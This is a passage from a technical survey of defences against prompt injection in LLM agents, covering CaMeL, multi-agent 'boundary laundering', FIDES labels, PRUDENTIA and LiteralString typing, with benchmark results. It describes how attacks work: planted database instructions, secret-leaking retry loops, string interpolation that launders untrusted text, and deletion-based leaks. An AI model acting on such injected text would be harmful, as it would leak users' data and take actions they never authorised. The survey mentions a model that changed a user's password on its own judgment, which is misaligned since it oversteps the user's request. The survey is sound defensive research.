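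CaMeL also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the user's emails or files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

### The prompt that CaMeL trusts

CaMeL protects the plan from text that arrives through tools, but it assumes that the privileged model's prompt is safe. Nikolaou and colleagues list the system prompt, the user's prompt and the output of some tools as trusted in CaMeL's threat model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds tool descriptions to the trusted information that may determine a plan.

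If the support assistant's developer adopted CaMeL but left `start_session` unchanged, all five paths would stay open, because the function builds the privileged model's prompt before the interpreter starts. CaMeL would therefore treat everything in that prompt as trusted.

To benefit from CaMeL, the developer would have to keep only `BASE` in the system message and provide the product name, note and email through tools that the plan can call. A stored summary would have to keep its list of sources between sessions. On Path 4, the developer would have to write the descriptions of the courier's tools. A static check like CodeQL's could warn the team if someone later put `product` back into the system message.

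### Three gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found three places where CaMeL loses track of a flow. One is Fenton's counterexample, here applied to a secret bank balance. In condensed form:

```python
poor = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(OUTSIDER, "yes")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program can leak private data through a branch it skips. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, changes it to false if a private balance is low, and then sends an email only if `rich` is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the second assignment, so `rich` stays true and public, and CaMeL allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL would block the email if the program tested the balance directly before sending it.

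An outsider can't directly supply this program, because the privileged model writes the plan without reading the outsider's text. But an ordinary plan could have the same structure. Suppose a plan for the support assistant starts with `block = REFUND` and changes it to `GENERAL` if the email does not mention a refund. If the email does mention one, the plan skips the second assignment, so `block` keeps both the value the sender wants and its trusted label.

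CaMeL's retry loop can also leak secrets. When a plan fails, the privileged model writes a new one, and ordinary Python code outside the interpreter controls the loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of that size per run. But CaMeL starts each attempt with no taint from the last, so a loop that changes its test based on earlier results can extract the whole secret. With k attempts it can distinguish 2ᵏ values, so 20 attempts are enough to find a whole-number balance below a million. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but Garby and colleagues note that this provides no formal guarantee.

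The last gap concerns strings. If a plan inserts an untrusted value into a string literal, CaMeL treats the result as trusted:

```python
line = f"Product: {product}"    # product untrusted, line trusted
```

Garby and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, as an example of behaviour that could be regarded as a bug.

For prompt templates, this is the most serious of the three. The other two require a particular arrangement of branches or many attempts, and they leak a bit at a time. String interpolation copies the outsider's entire text, and most context assembly code uses it to fill templates. If a developer used this interpreter to protect the system message on Path 1 and wrote the join as above, the customer's text would arrive with a trusted label and pass every check.

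The interpreter can fix this simply by applying Denning's join to the string's parts. But every language feature needs a correct rule of this kind, and CaMeL has no proof that its rules are complete. Partly for this reason, Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, an agent language with such a proof.

### Instructions passed between agents

Interpolation causes a related problem when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator divided up the work, a second agent queried a database, and a third sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants over Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

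The first two agents handled the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about which requests users can make, any such hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data.

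Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two arguments, `message` and `variables`. The receiving privileged model reads `message` but can refer to the contents of `variables` only by name. The interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output, so it must track interpolated strings correctly. This separation resembles a parameterised query, except that a quarantined model may still read the values in `variables` and be misled by them.

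The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The models differed widely, however, and without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

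These tests used no policies, so any loss of usefulness comes from separating the two models. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

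Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers had to add the output format to every tool description to get reasonable results. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the output.

### The cost of policy checks

Policies have a separate drawback. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 user tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite, trying each task three times. The table shows tasks completed when there was no attack, and attacks resisted among the runs that finished.

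| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either side of each completion rate. But a separate test showed the same pattern. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on the 21 tasks of the Slack suite with four recent models. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Its "strict" and "normal" modes gave almost identical results.

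Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. For example, a user may ask it to pay a bill stored in a file, while the policy requires the recipient to come from a trusted source. No plan can satisfy both the request and the policy, however good the model is. Stronger models should therefore reduce the losses from separation much more than the losses from policies. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four models with policies on, still completed only 6 of the 21 Slack tasks.

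AgentDojo counts a blocked task as a failure, but in practice the assistant could handle some of these tasks by asking the user to approve the payment. Willison doubts that this works well, because people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison still finds permission rules hard to get right after two decades of involvement in application security.

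AgentDojo probably understates the security benefit of policies. With policies off, only five attacks succeeded across the two banking reruns, and none did in Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests. But most of the benchmark's attacks need a tool call that the user's task doesn't involve, and separation already prevents those. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 banking combinations of task and attack in this group. The benchmark has fewer attacks like the one on Bob's document, which uses a call already in the plan and so takes a policy to stop.

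### A file that contains the instructions

Two of the five successful banking attacks were in the group that separation should have prevented. Both were on task 12, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model can't read the file, so it can't know which steps to plan. Instead it wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file contained. A simplified version might look like this:

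```python
steps = ask_quarantined("List the steps in this file", text, Steps)
for s in steps:
    if s.action == "send_money":
        send_money(s.recipient, s.amount)
    elif s.action == "update_password":
        update_password(s.password)
    # and so on, with one branch for each tool
```

The privileged model wrote this program before anyone read the file, so formally its control flow is intact. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition lets untrusted data choose among a plan's existing branches but not add new ones. This plan has a branch for every tool, and the loop can run them in any order. Whoever writes the file can therefore use all the tools with any arguments, and the separation provides no protection. A policy can still block the payment, because the capability attached to the recipient shows that this value came from the file.

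*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the pattern to agents that operate a computer's screen. It points out that the pattern cannot handle tasks whose necessary actions appear only in untrusted data. The loop completes such a task only by giving up the protection. A support clerk who told the assistant to do whatever a customer's email asks could get the same kind of plan.

### Checking a plan before it runs

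CaMeL checks a policy only when the plan reaches the tool call, by which time earlier steps may have sent messages or changed records. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine, marks each value with its origin and passes the result to a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution. The policies are formulas in temporal logic, such as

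AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "always, on every path", so the formula requires a trusted recipient whenever the plan sends a direct message. Temporal logic can also express rules about a whole run that CaMeL's checks on single calls can't naturally cover. For example, a rule can require the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens.

If a plan violates a policy, the model checker produces an execution in which the violation occurs. CaMeLoT sends a description of this execution to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. No tool has run yet, so the description can't contain secrets or outsiders' text from tool output. This avoids the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop.

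CaMeLoT can check 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeL still enforces these six policies. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on all 97 user tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems completed 42 tasks and blocked 17. On another 22, both allowed a plan that failed. They disagreed on the remaining 16, mostly because CaMeL blocked a plan for a reason that appeared only at run time.

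An early check saves time and avoids half-finished work, but these results don't show that it makes more tasks possible. The researchers turned off plan repair for this comparison, except where the code used an operation that CaMeLoT did not support. Repair could help when the first plan contains an avoidable mistake, but it can't help with the bill in the file, because every useful plan has to take the recipient from that file.

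### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they propose building agents that do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to apply this principle, including Willison's dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach.

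| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data. | The contents of a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | The answer for that document |
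| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name. | The values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL. | The values, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose. | The query that the model made from the request |

Context minimisation addresses hostile users, a threat that the other patterns mostly leave open. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the program then removes the request, so the instruction is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote.

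Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent and suggest the dual-LLM pattern for five of them. For a customer service chatbot, they recommend the action selector or context minimisation. The support assistant has to read customers' emails and help a clerk act on them, so an action selector would be too limited. Map-reduce could handle part of the job by having a separate model read each email and return only whether it asks for a refund, so the sender could influence only that answer. The developer would still have to decide what the assistant may do when the answer is yes.

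These patterns often depend on a format too narrow to carry an instruction. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strict interface description, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this limit is safe and gives the counterexample `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, a 29-character method name that refers to a command that deletes files.

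## FIDES: labels on every message in the agent's context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that attaches a label to every message in the conversation and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can react to each result, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write a whole plan before any tool returns a result.

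### The planning loop

Costa and colleagues split an agent into a *planning loop*, which calls the model and the tools, and a *planner*, a function that decides what the loop does next. In simplified form:

```python
while True:
    action = planner(message)
    if action.kind == "query":
        message = model(action.history, action.tools)
    elif action.kind == "call":
        message = action.tool(world, action.args)
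    else:
        return action.reply
```

The *basic planner* works like the support assistant's `run_agent`, sending the whole history to the model and making whatever tool call the model requests.

In the version with taint tracking, every message has a label with two parts. One is its integrity, T or U. The other is its confidentiality, which can be a set of people who may read it. In a join, U wins over T, and only the readers in both sets remain. Labels spread by three rules:

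- context after a message = context before ⊔ label of the message
- model's reply = context ⊔ label of the tool list
- tool result = label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments ⊔ labels of the stored data it may read

The second rule is conservative because the loop can't detect which messages the model used. Any stored data that a tool may change also gets the label of the tool's result, so the taint persists in a database or calendar after the conversation ends.

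### The moment when sending mail becomes forbidden

Costa and colleagues' example is a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about a project and wants it sent to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Call the user Ana, the manager Mia, a colleague who has written a progress report Ben, and the attacker Eve. The labels then develop like this:

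| Message | Its label | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| system message and Ana's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| model's call to read the emails | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| Ben's report, copied to Mia | (U, {Ana, Ben, Mia}) | (U, {Ana, Ben, Mia}) |
| Eve's email | (U, {Ana, Eve}) | (U, {Ana}) |
| model's call to send an email | (U, {Ana}) | the policy blocks the call |

Ben's report has the label U because the planner treats the body of any email as untrusted, whoever sent it.

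FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a *consequential* call, one that changes or sends something, only if its integrity is T. Under this policy, the agent can no longer send mail once Ben's report enters the context, before Eve's email has any effect. The second allows data to go only to people who may already read it. Under this policy, the agent can still email Mia after Ben's report enters the context, but not after Eve's email does, because Mia was not a recipient of Eve's email.

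In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email if the call passes either test. With only Ben's report in the context, the agent could therefore send it to Mia. Once Eve's email is also in the context, the agent can't write to Eve, which stops the attack, but it can't write to Mia either. Eve can still stop the agent from doing its job by sending Ana an email.

A join never lowers a label, so no later message can make the context trusted again, which leads to over-tainting. If the agent next reads a page of company policy that only the company's lawyers can edit, the result is still labeled U because the agent made the call from an untrusted context.

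### Hiding results in variables

The first remedy in FIDES is a more selective form of the one used in the dual-LLM pattern. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding a field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible. In a bank statement, for example, the model might see amounts and dates but not the description the payer typed.

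Ana's request then takes three calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)                      -> #read_emails_0
query_llm("Summarise", #read_emails_0)     -> #query_llm_0
send_email(to=Mia, message=#query_llm_0)
```

`query_llm` is a quarantined model without tools. The planner has seen no untrusted text when it makes the third call, so the call and the recipient have integrity T, while the message keeps the label (U, {Ana}). The call fails the readers' test but passes the integrity test, so the email goes out. Allowing this, which is called *robust declassification*, is reasonable because in a trusted context the decision to show Mia the emails can only have come from Ana. Eve can still make the summary false or empty.

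FIDES can also open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, which CaMeL's privileged model cannot do. The contents then enter the context and taint it. Some requests require this. For example, if a user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, the right calls depend on the list's contents. Costa and colleagues call such a task *data dependent*, meaning that no single sequence of calls is correct for all possible contents of the data.

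### How much an attacker can say in one answer

The second remedy is to extract only the information the planner needs from the variable. If Ana asks the agent to check an email for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner needs only a yes or no to decide what to do next, so it can request a Boolean from the quarantined model. *Constrained decoding* forces the model's output into that type by ruling out every token that would break the format. The planner then inspects the Boolean instead of the email.

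FIDES adds the type to the label. Types form their own lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ string

A policy can then allow consequential calls after an untrusted Boolean but not after an untrusted string. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so the attacker's room for manoeuvre is easy to work out:

| Type of answer | Possible values | Bits at most |
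|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| one of three named actions | 3 | 1.6 |
| a day in a given year | 365 | 8.5 |
| a whole number below a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| a 30-character method name | 63³⁰ | 179 |
| 500 printable characters | 95⁵⁰⁰ | 3,285 |
| text of any length | no limit | no limit |

One bit can't contain an instruction to email a password to someone. A 30-character name can, as Willison's counterexample to that limit showed.

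The label records the type of an answer but not the number of answers. Joining bool with bool gives bool, so a context with 20 untrusted yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one, even though an attacker may have chosen all 20 bits. The planner decides which questions to ask, which limits the danger, but a policy based only on the label can't limit the total number of bits.

The number of bits also does not measure damage. On Path 5, the single bit that records whether an email asks for a refund may trigger a payment.

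### Explicit secrecy

The property that Costa and colleagues say the loop can enforce is called *explicit secrecy*. Take any part of a run and let g be its overall effect on stored data. Let d₁ =_L d₂ mean that two states of the data look the same to an outsider, who sees only public values. The property is

d₁ =_L d₂  ⇒  g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

If the agent takes the same steps on two states that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same. This property rules out copying a secret into a public place, directly or through a chain of tools. Costa and colleagues give the definitions and a supporting lemma, but do not fully prove that the loop has the property. They also treat the model as deterministic and leave out side channels such as timing.

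The property compares effects only within a single path, so an outsider may learn something from which path the agent took. The loop still catches some of these implicit flows, because a call that the model makes after reading a secret inherits the secret's label. But it can't label a call that never happens, so a skipped tool call can leak information just as a skipped assignment does in Fenton's counterexample.

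*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses such an omission. An outsider shares a page that lists true and invented facts about someone's health and asks the victim's agent to delete the wrong entries. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries left on the page are the true ones. On a live agent connected to Gmail and Notion, the attack leaked 34.7 per cent of the sensitive items when the defence relied on the model's own judgment. It leaked none when the defence was FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' own system, which intercepts every write and compares it with the protected records.

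They did not test FIDES. It would need a policy that treats deleting an entry on a shared page as sending data, but in Costa and colleagues' experiments, the tools that delete files and emails had only an integrity check.

Full noninterference would cover these cases, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because, after any call that might read a secret, the agent could no longer call any tool that might write something public.

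### AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1

In the main results, FIDES completed more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are averages over the four suites, and both planners had policy checks. The table also includes the basic planner without checks, and shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
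|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Variables therefore recover some of the performance lost to the policies, and more with the stronger model, but even with o1 FIDES finished 23 points below an unprotected agent. Travel does not show this gain. Many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the basic planner loses little there, while FIDES loses performance when the model makes mistakes with variables.

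With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose model can still read a variable and follow instructions inside it. With checks, none succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them after review. For all planners, they excluded attacks whose calls the policy had blocked or whose actions it permits, and attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as by planting a hotel recommendation.

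The clean score depends partly on a favourable labelling choice. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks targets it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field mislabelled as trusted. Developers don't have a list of the attacks they will face. In one banking task, the model saw an unusually large transaction, judged it suspicious and changed the user's password. The context still counted as trusted because transaction amounts were labelled trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

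The policy for payments is also weaker than CaMeL's. In the formal model, a consequential call needs trusted arguments. In the experiments, only the decision to call `send_money` must be trusted, and the recipient can come from an untrusted source. If Ana asks the agent to pay a bill and Eve has changed the account number on it, the policy lets the payment through, which is another form of the attack on Bob's document. The looser rule allows bill-paying tasks that CaMeL's policy blocks, so the two systems' scores with policies switched on do not measure the same protection.

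### Planning around the policies

Many agents ask a person to approve a consequential call instead of blocking it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count how often an agent has to ask. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies, requiring it to justify opening a variable before doing so, and letting it ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that follows. For an email with ten tasks, the agent then asks once instead of ten times.

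The table gives their results with GPT-5. The last column is the total number of approvals and endorsements across all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no human help | With unlimited help | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
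| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels improve autonomy even without variables, because the agent no longer has to ask for approval of calls that the policy allows. PRUDENTIA's gain, however, depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5 per cent of tasks unaided, compared with 50.3 per cent for FIDES. It also cost more on the banking tasks with GPT-4o, averaging 3.9 US cents, compared with 1.5 for FIDES and 0.4 for the basic agent with labels, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

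On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking the user anything. Between 15 and 61 per cent of the attacks diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and website. But the only user tasks were commenting on a post and upvoting it, neither of which requires the agent to read untrusted text.

A mistaken endorsement is riskier than a mistaken approval. Approving a bad call lets that one call through, but endorsing an email with a hidden instruction puts the instruction in a trusted context, where the agent can act on it with any tool. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that a human would catch such an instruction, and they leave the design of the dialogue to future work.

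### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The developer labels the text of an issue as untrusted and declares that `write_file` does not accept an untrusted context and that `post_comment` accepts only public data. If an injected instruction makes the agent read a file of secrets, the read succeeds, but the context becomes private and the framework blocks the comment that would publish the secrets. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results in variables.

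The product still has the over-tainting problem. With hiding turned off, one issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that issue from the context. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or weaken when the agent condenses its history.

FIDES also needs a default label for data that nobody has labelled. In the May announcement, the default for an unlabelled tool was "trusted". Microsoft's documentation now lists "untrusted" as the default for such a tool's output, which is safer because a forgotten label then causes a blocked call rather than an attack.

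Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, and in GitHub's MCP server. The server labels issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post in public, which blocks the known attack in which someone uses a public issue to request the contents of a private repository. The labels are coarse, though. If an employee pastes a bug report from a customer's email into a private repository, the server labels that text as trusted.

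### Removing labels that the answer does not need

Variables keep untrusted text out of the context. Researchers have also tried letting the text in and then working out whether a particular reply depends on it. Costa and colleagues mention an earlier method that finds a subset of the messages sufficient to produce a comparable reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The new reply needs only the labels of those messages. FIDES could use such a method, but Costa and colleagues kept the conservative rule for simplicity.

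*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the dependence in bits. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how much the next token's probabilities change. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 from the developer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest. A proof checked in Lean shows that the measure does not underestimate the flow, but only for small changes around the given prompt.

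The limitation to small changes matters when a model is confident in its answer. Suppose the model is asked "does this email ask for a refund?" and gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.99. A small change in the email hardly moves that probability, even if the answer depends entirely on the email. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that measures of this kind contain a factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the signal shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

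Sightline, their tool, uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer model moves information between positions in the text. They proved that if no attention leads from a passage to the answer, small changes in the passage cannot affect the answer. But a model gives a little attention to almost everything, including text it doesn't use, and a passage that receives very little can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses a chosen share of true flows.

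With that share set at 1 per cent, Sightline removed between 44 and 66 per cent of the false flows in programs it had not seen, depending on the model. GIF's measure removed at most 12 per cent under the same calibration. In an agent with information-flow control, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and the integrity policy still blocked every attack call.

That is a substantial improvement, but it replaces a rule with a probability. The 1 per cent figure holds for calls that resemble the calibration data, which Xu and colleagues built from ordinary, plausible values. An attacker can deliberately search for wording that the tool misses. There is also less to gain at ordinary call sites than the term "over-tainting" suggests, because only 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs the researchers examined had no effect on the output.

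An auditor who uses labels to reconstruct what happened can also miss flows. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that on the paper's own benchmark of source-to-sink flows, FIDES had an F1 of 0.522 and the paper's tool, NeuroTaint, had 0.928.

### The system message is trusted by assumption

All of these guarantees depend on the first row of Ana's table, where the system message has the label T. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are trusted. Their planners also give the list of tools the lowest label, trusted and public, on every call to the model. As a result, malicious text in a system prompt or a tool description is out of scope, as Kolluri and colleagues state.

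The support assistant breaks the assumption before the loop begins. On Path 2, `start_session` joins a customer's note to `BASE`, and FIDES receives one finished string:

| | Label of the system message |
|---|---|
| Denning's join | T ⊔ U = U |
| what FIDES assumes | T |

If the note contains an instruction, the model reads it in a context labelled T. Every integrity check then passes, including the check on `issue_refund`, and the log shows a trusted call. On Path 4, the courier company's descriptions enter the tool list, which is also labelled T. Paths 1, 3 and 5 fail in the same way. On Path 3, the loop would keep the right label on a summary that one of its own tools saved, but `start_session` loads the summary outside the loop and pastes it in as plain text.

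The developer could override the default and give the system message its true label, U. That would end the silent failure, but the agent couldn't do its job, because FIDES would block consequential calls from the first turn. FIDES would also stop hiding untrusted results, because it hides a field only if the field would raise the context's label, and U is already the highest integrity label. Path 4 has the same problem. The rule for the model's reply can include the tool list's label, but setting that label to U makes every reply untrusted.

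Microsoft's extension of MCP lets a server send labels for its results and a policy for each tool in the metadata of its ordinary messages. On Path 4, the courier company would then write the tool descriptions, the labels and the policies, and the developer would be trusting it with all three. Microsoft also offers a gateway in which the developer writes the labels and policies for someone else's server. That suits this case better, but a hostile description could still enter the tool list as trusted text.

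FIDES needs the same fix as CaMeL. The developer has to change the context assembly code so that the note, the email and the stored summary arrive through tools that label them U. FIDES can then hide them as it hides Ana's emails. It can't check that the developer has made this change, because it has no information about how the program built the system message. A static analyser could check this, but CodeQL's default query usually misses Path 2 and always misses Path 4.

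The note also needs the correct label after it is moved. Microsoft's documentation gives an internal database as an example of trusted data. A developer who follows that example will label the customer's note T, and FIDES will show it to the planner in full.

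## String types and Language-Based Agent Control: letting the type checker refuse a flow

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the system message is trustworthy, and neither examines the code that builds it. A type checker can examine that code before it runs and reject any line that passes the wrong kind of string to the system message. Python has had a suitable type, `LiteralString`, since version 3.11. *PEP 675* (Srinivasan and Bleaney, 2021) proposed it as a defence against SQL injection. The type accepts only strings that a program builds from *literals*, the quoted strings in its own source code.

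### Paths 1 and 5 under LiteralString

Srinivasan and Bleaney's main example is a database library that declares its command parameter as `LiteralString`, so a visitor's text can only go in as a parameter. A developer can declare the system message in the same way. For the support assistant, with `REFUND` and `GENERAL` declared like `BASE`, this might look as follows:

```python
BASE: LiteralString = "You help our support staff. Follow company policy."

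def system_message(text: LiteralString):
    return {"role": "system", "content": text}

# Path 1
text = BASE + "\nProduct: " + request.args["product"]
system_message(text)      # error: expected LiteralString, got str

# Path 5
text = BASE + "\n" + (REFUND if "refund" in email else GENERAL)
system_message(text)      # accepted
```

When a program joins or formats strings, the result is a `LiteralString` only if every part is one; otherwise it is a `str`. This rule is Denning's join, with `LiteralString` as the trusted class and `str` as the untrusted one. On Path 1 the request parameter is a `str`, so the joined text is too, and the checker rejects the call.

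The type needs no list of sources, because it treats everything except literals as untrusted. The type checker rejects path 2 if `load_note` is declared to return `str`, although CodeQL's default query usually misses that path. It rejects path 3 for the same reason. The checker doesn't need to analyze what a model does with its prompt, because a model's reply is never a literal.

On Path 5, both alternatives are literals, so the checker accepts the result whatever condition chooses between them. Volpano and colleagues' security type system would reject it because the condition is untrusted. A reader commenting on LWN's *A literal string type for Python* (2022) objected that a program's user can sometimes gain arbitrary control over a string that still counts as literal.

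A dictionary shows how this can happen:

```python
PRODUCTS: dict[str, LiteralString] = {"kettle": "kettle", "lamp": "lamp"}
text = BASE + "\nProduct: " + PRODUCTS[request.args["product"]]
```

This repairs Path 1 with an allowlist, and the checker accepts the text because every value in the dictionary is a literal. But Srinivasan and Bleaney list similar code among the ways to defeat their type. If the dictionary maps each letter of the alphabet to itself, a program can rebuild any text one letter at a time, and the checker will accept the result.

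### Casts, untyped libraries and text that has to change

Srinivasan and Bleaney intended `LiteralString` to catch honest mistakes, and a developer can deliberately get around it. Writing `cast(LiteralString, text)` makes the checker treat any string as a literal, and a comment can silence the error. A reviewer can search the code for both. In effect, a cast is an endorsement, although nothing requires the developer to justify it.

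Untyped code is a bigger problem because it leaves no such trace. If a library has no type annotations, the checker gives its results the type `Any`, which it accepts everywhere. Python's standard function for reading JSON also returns `Any`. On Path 4, the courier company's tool descriptions probably arrive as JSON, so they could pass the check even if the developer had declared every description a `LiteralString`. Libraries written in other languages often come with separate annotation files, which the checker uses without verifying because it can't compare them with the code.

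The guarantee also depends on the checker. The widely used mypy has treated `LiteralString` as another name for `str`, and when it does, it accepts Path 1 too. In March 2026, mypy fully passed 81 of the 139 files in the official tests of Python's typing rules, while Microsoft's pyright passed 136, according to Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison*.

Text that varies at run time is harder to handle in a prompt than in a database query. In a sample of open-source projects, Srinivasan and Bleaney found that about 67 per cent of calls to a common database function already used a safe literal. The rest used a string variable that might be unsafe, and if it contained a visitor's text, the developer could move that text into a parameter. A prompt has no parameters, so a system message that includes today's date, the clerk's name or a policy loaded from a file fails the check, even if the company's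 staff wrote every word. A message that includes the number of open tickets also fails, although a number can't contain an instruction. The developer can move such text to a user message, with the drawbacks described for CodeQL's suggested repair, or use a cast. If a program needs many casts, reviewers are likely to stop looking at them.

For these reasons, a provider would find it hard to add the type to an existing SDK. The Python Steering Council's *Accepting PEP 675* predicted the same difficulty for widely used functions that already accept any string. A team can more easily put the type on its own `system_message` function and send every prompt through it. Srinivasan and Bleaney estimate that the check then takes seconds, while taint trackers such as CodeQL and Pysa take minutes. A proposal to add the type to PHP cites Google's and Facebook's use of the approach against other injection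 flaws.

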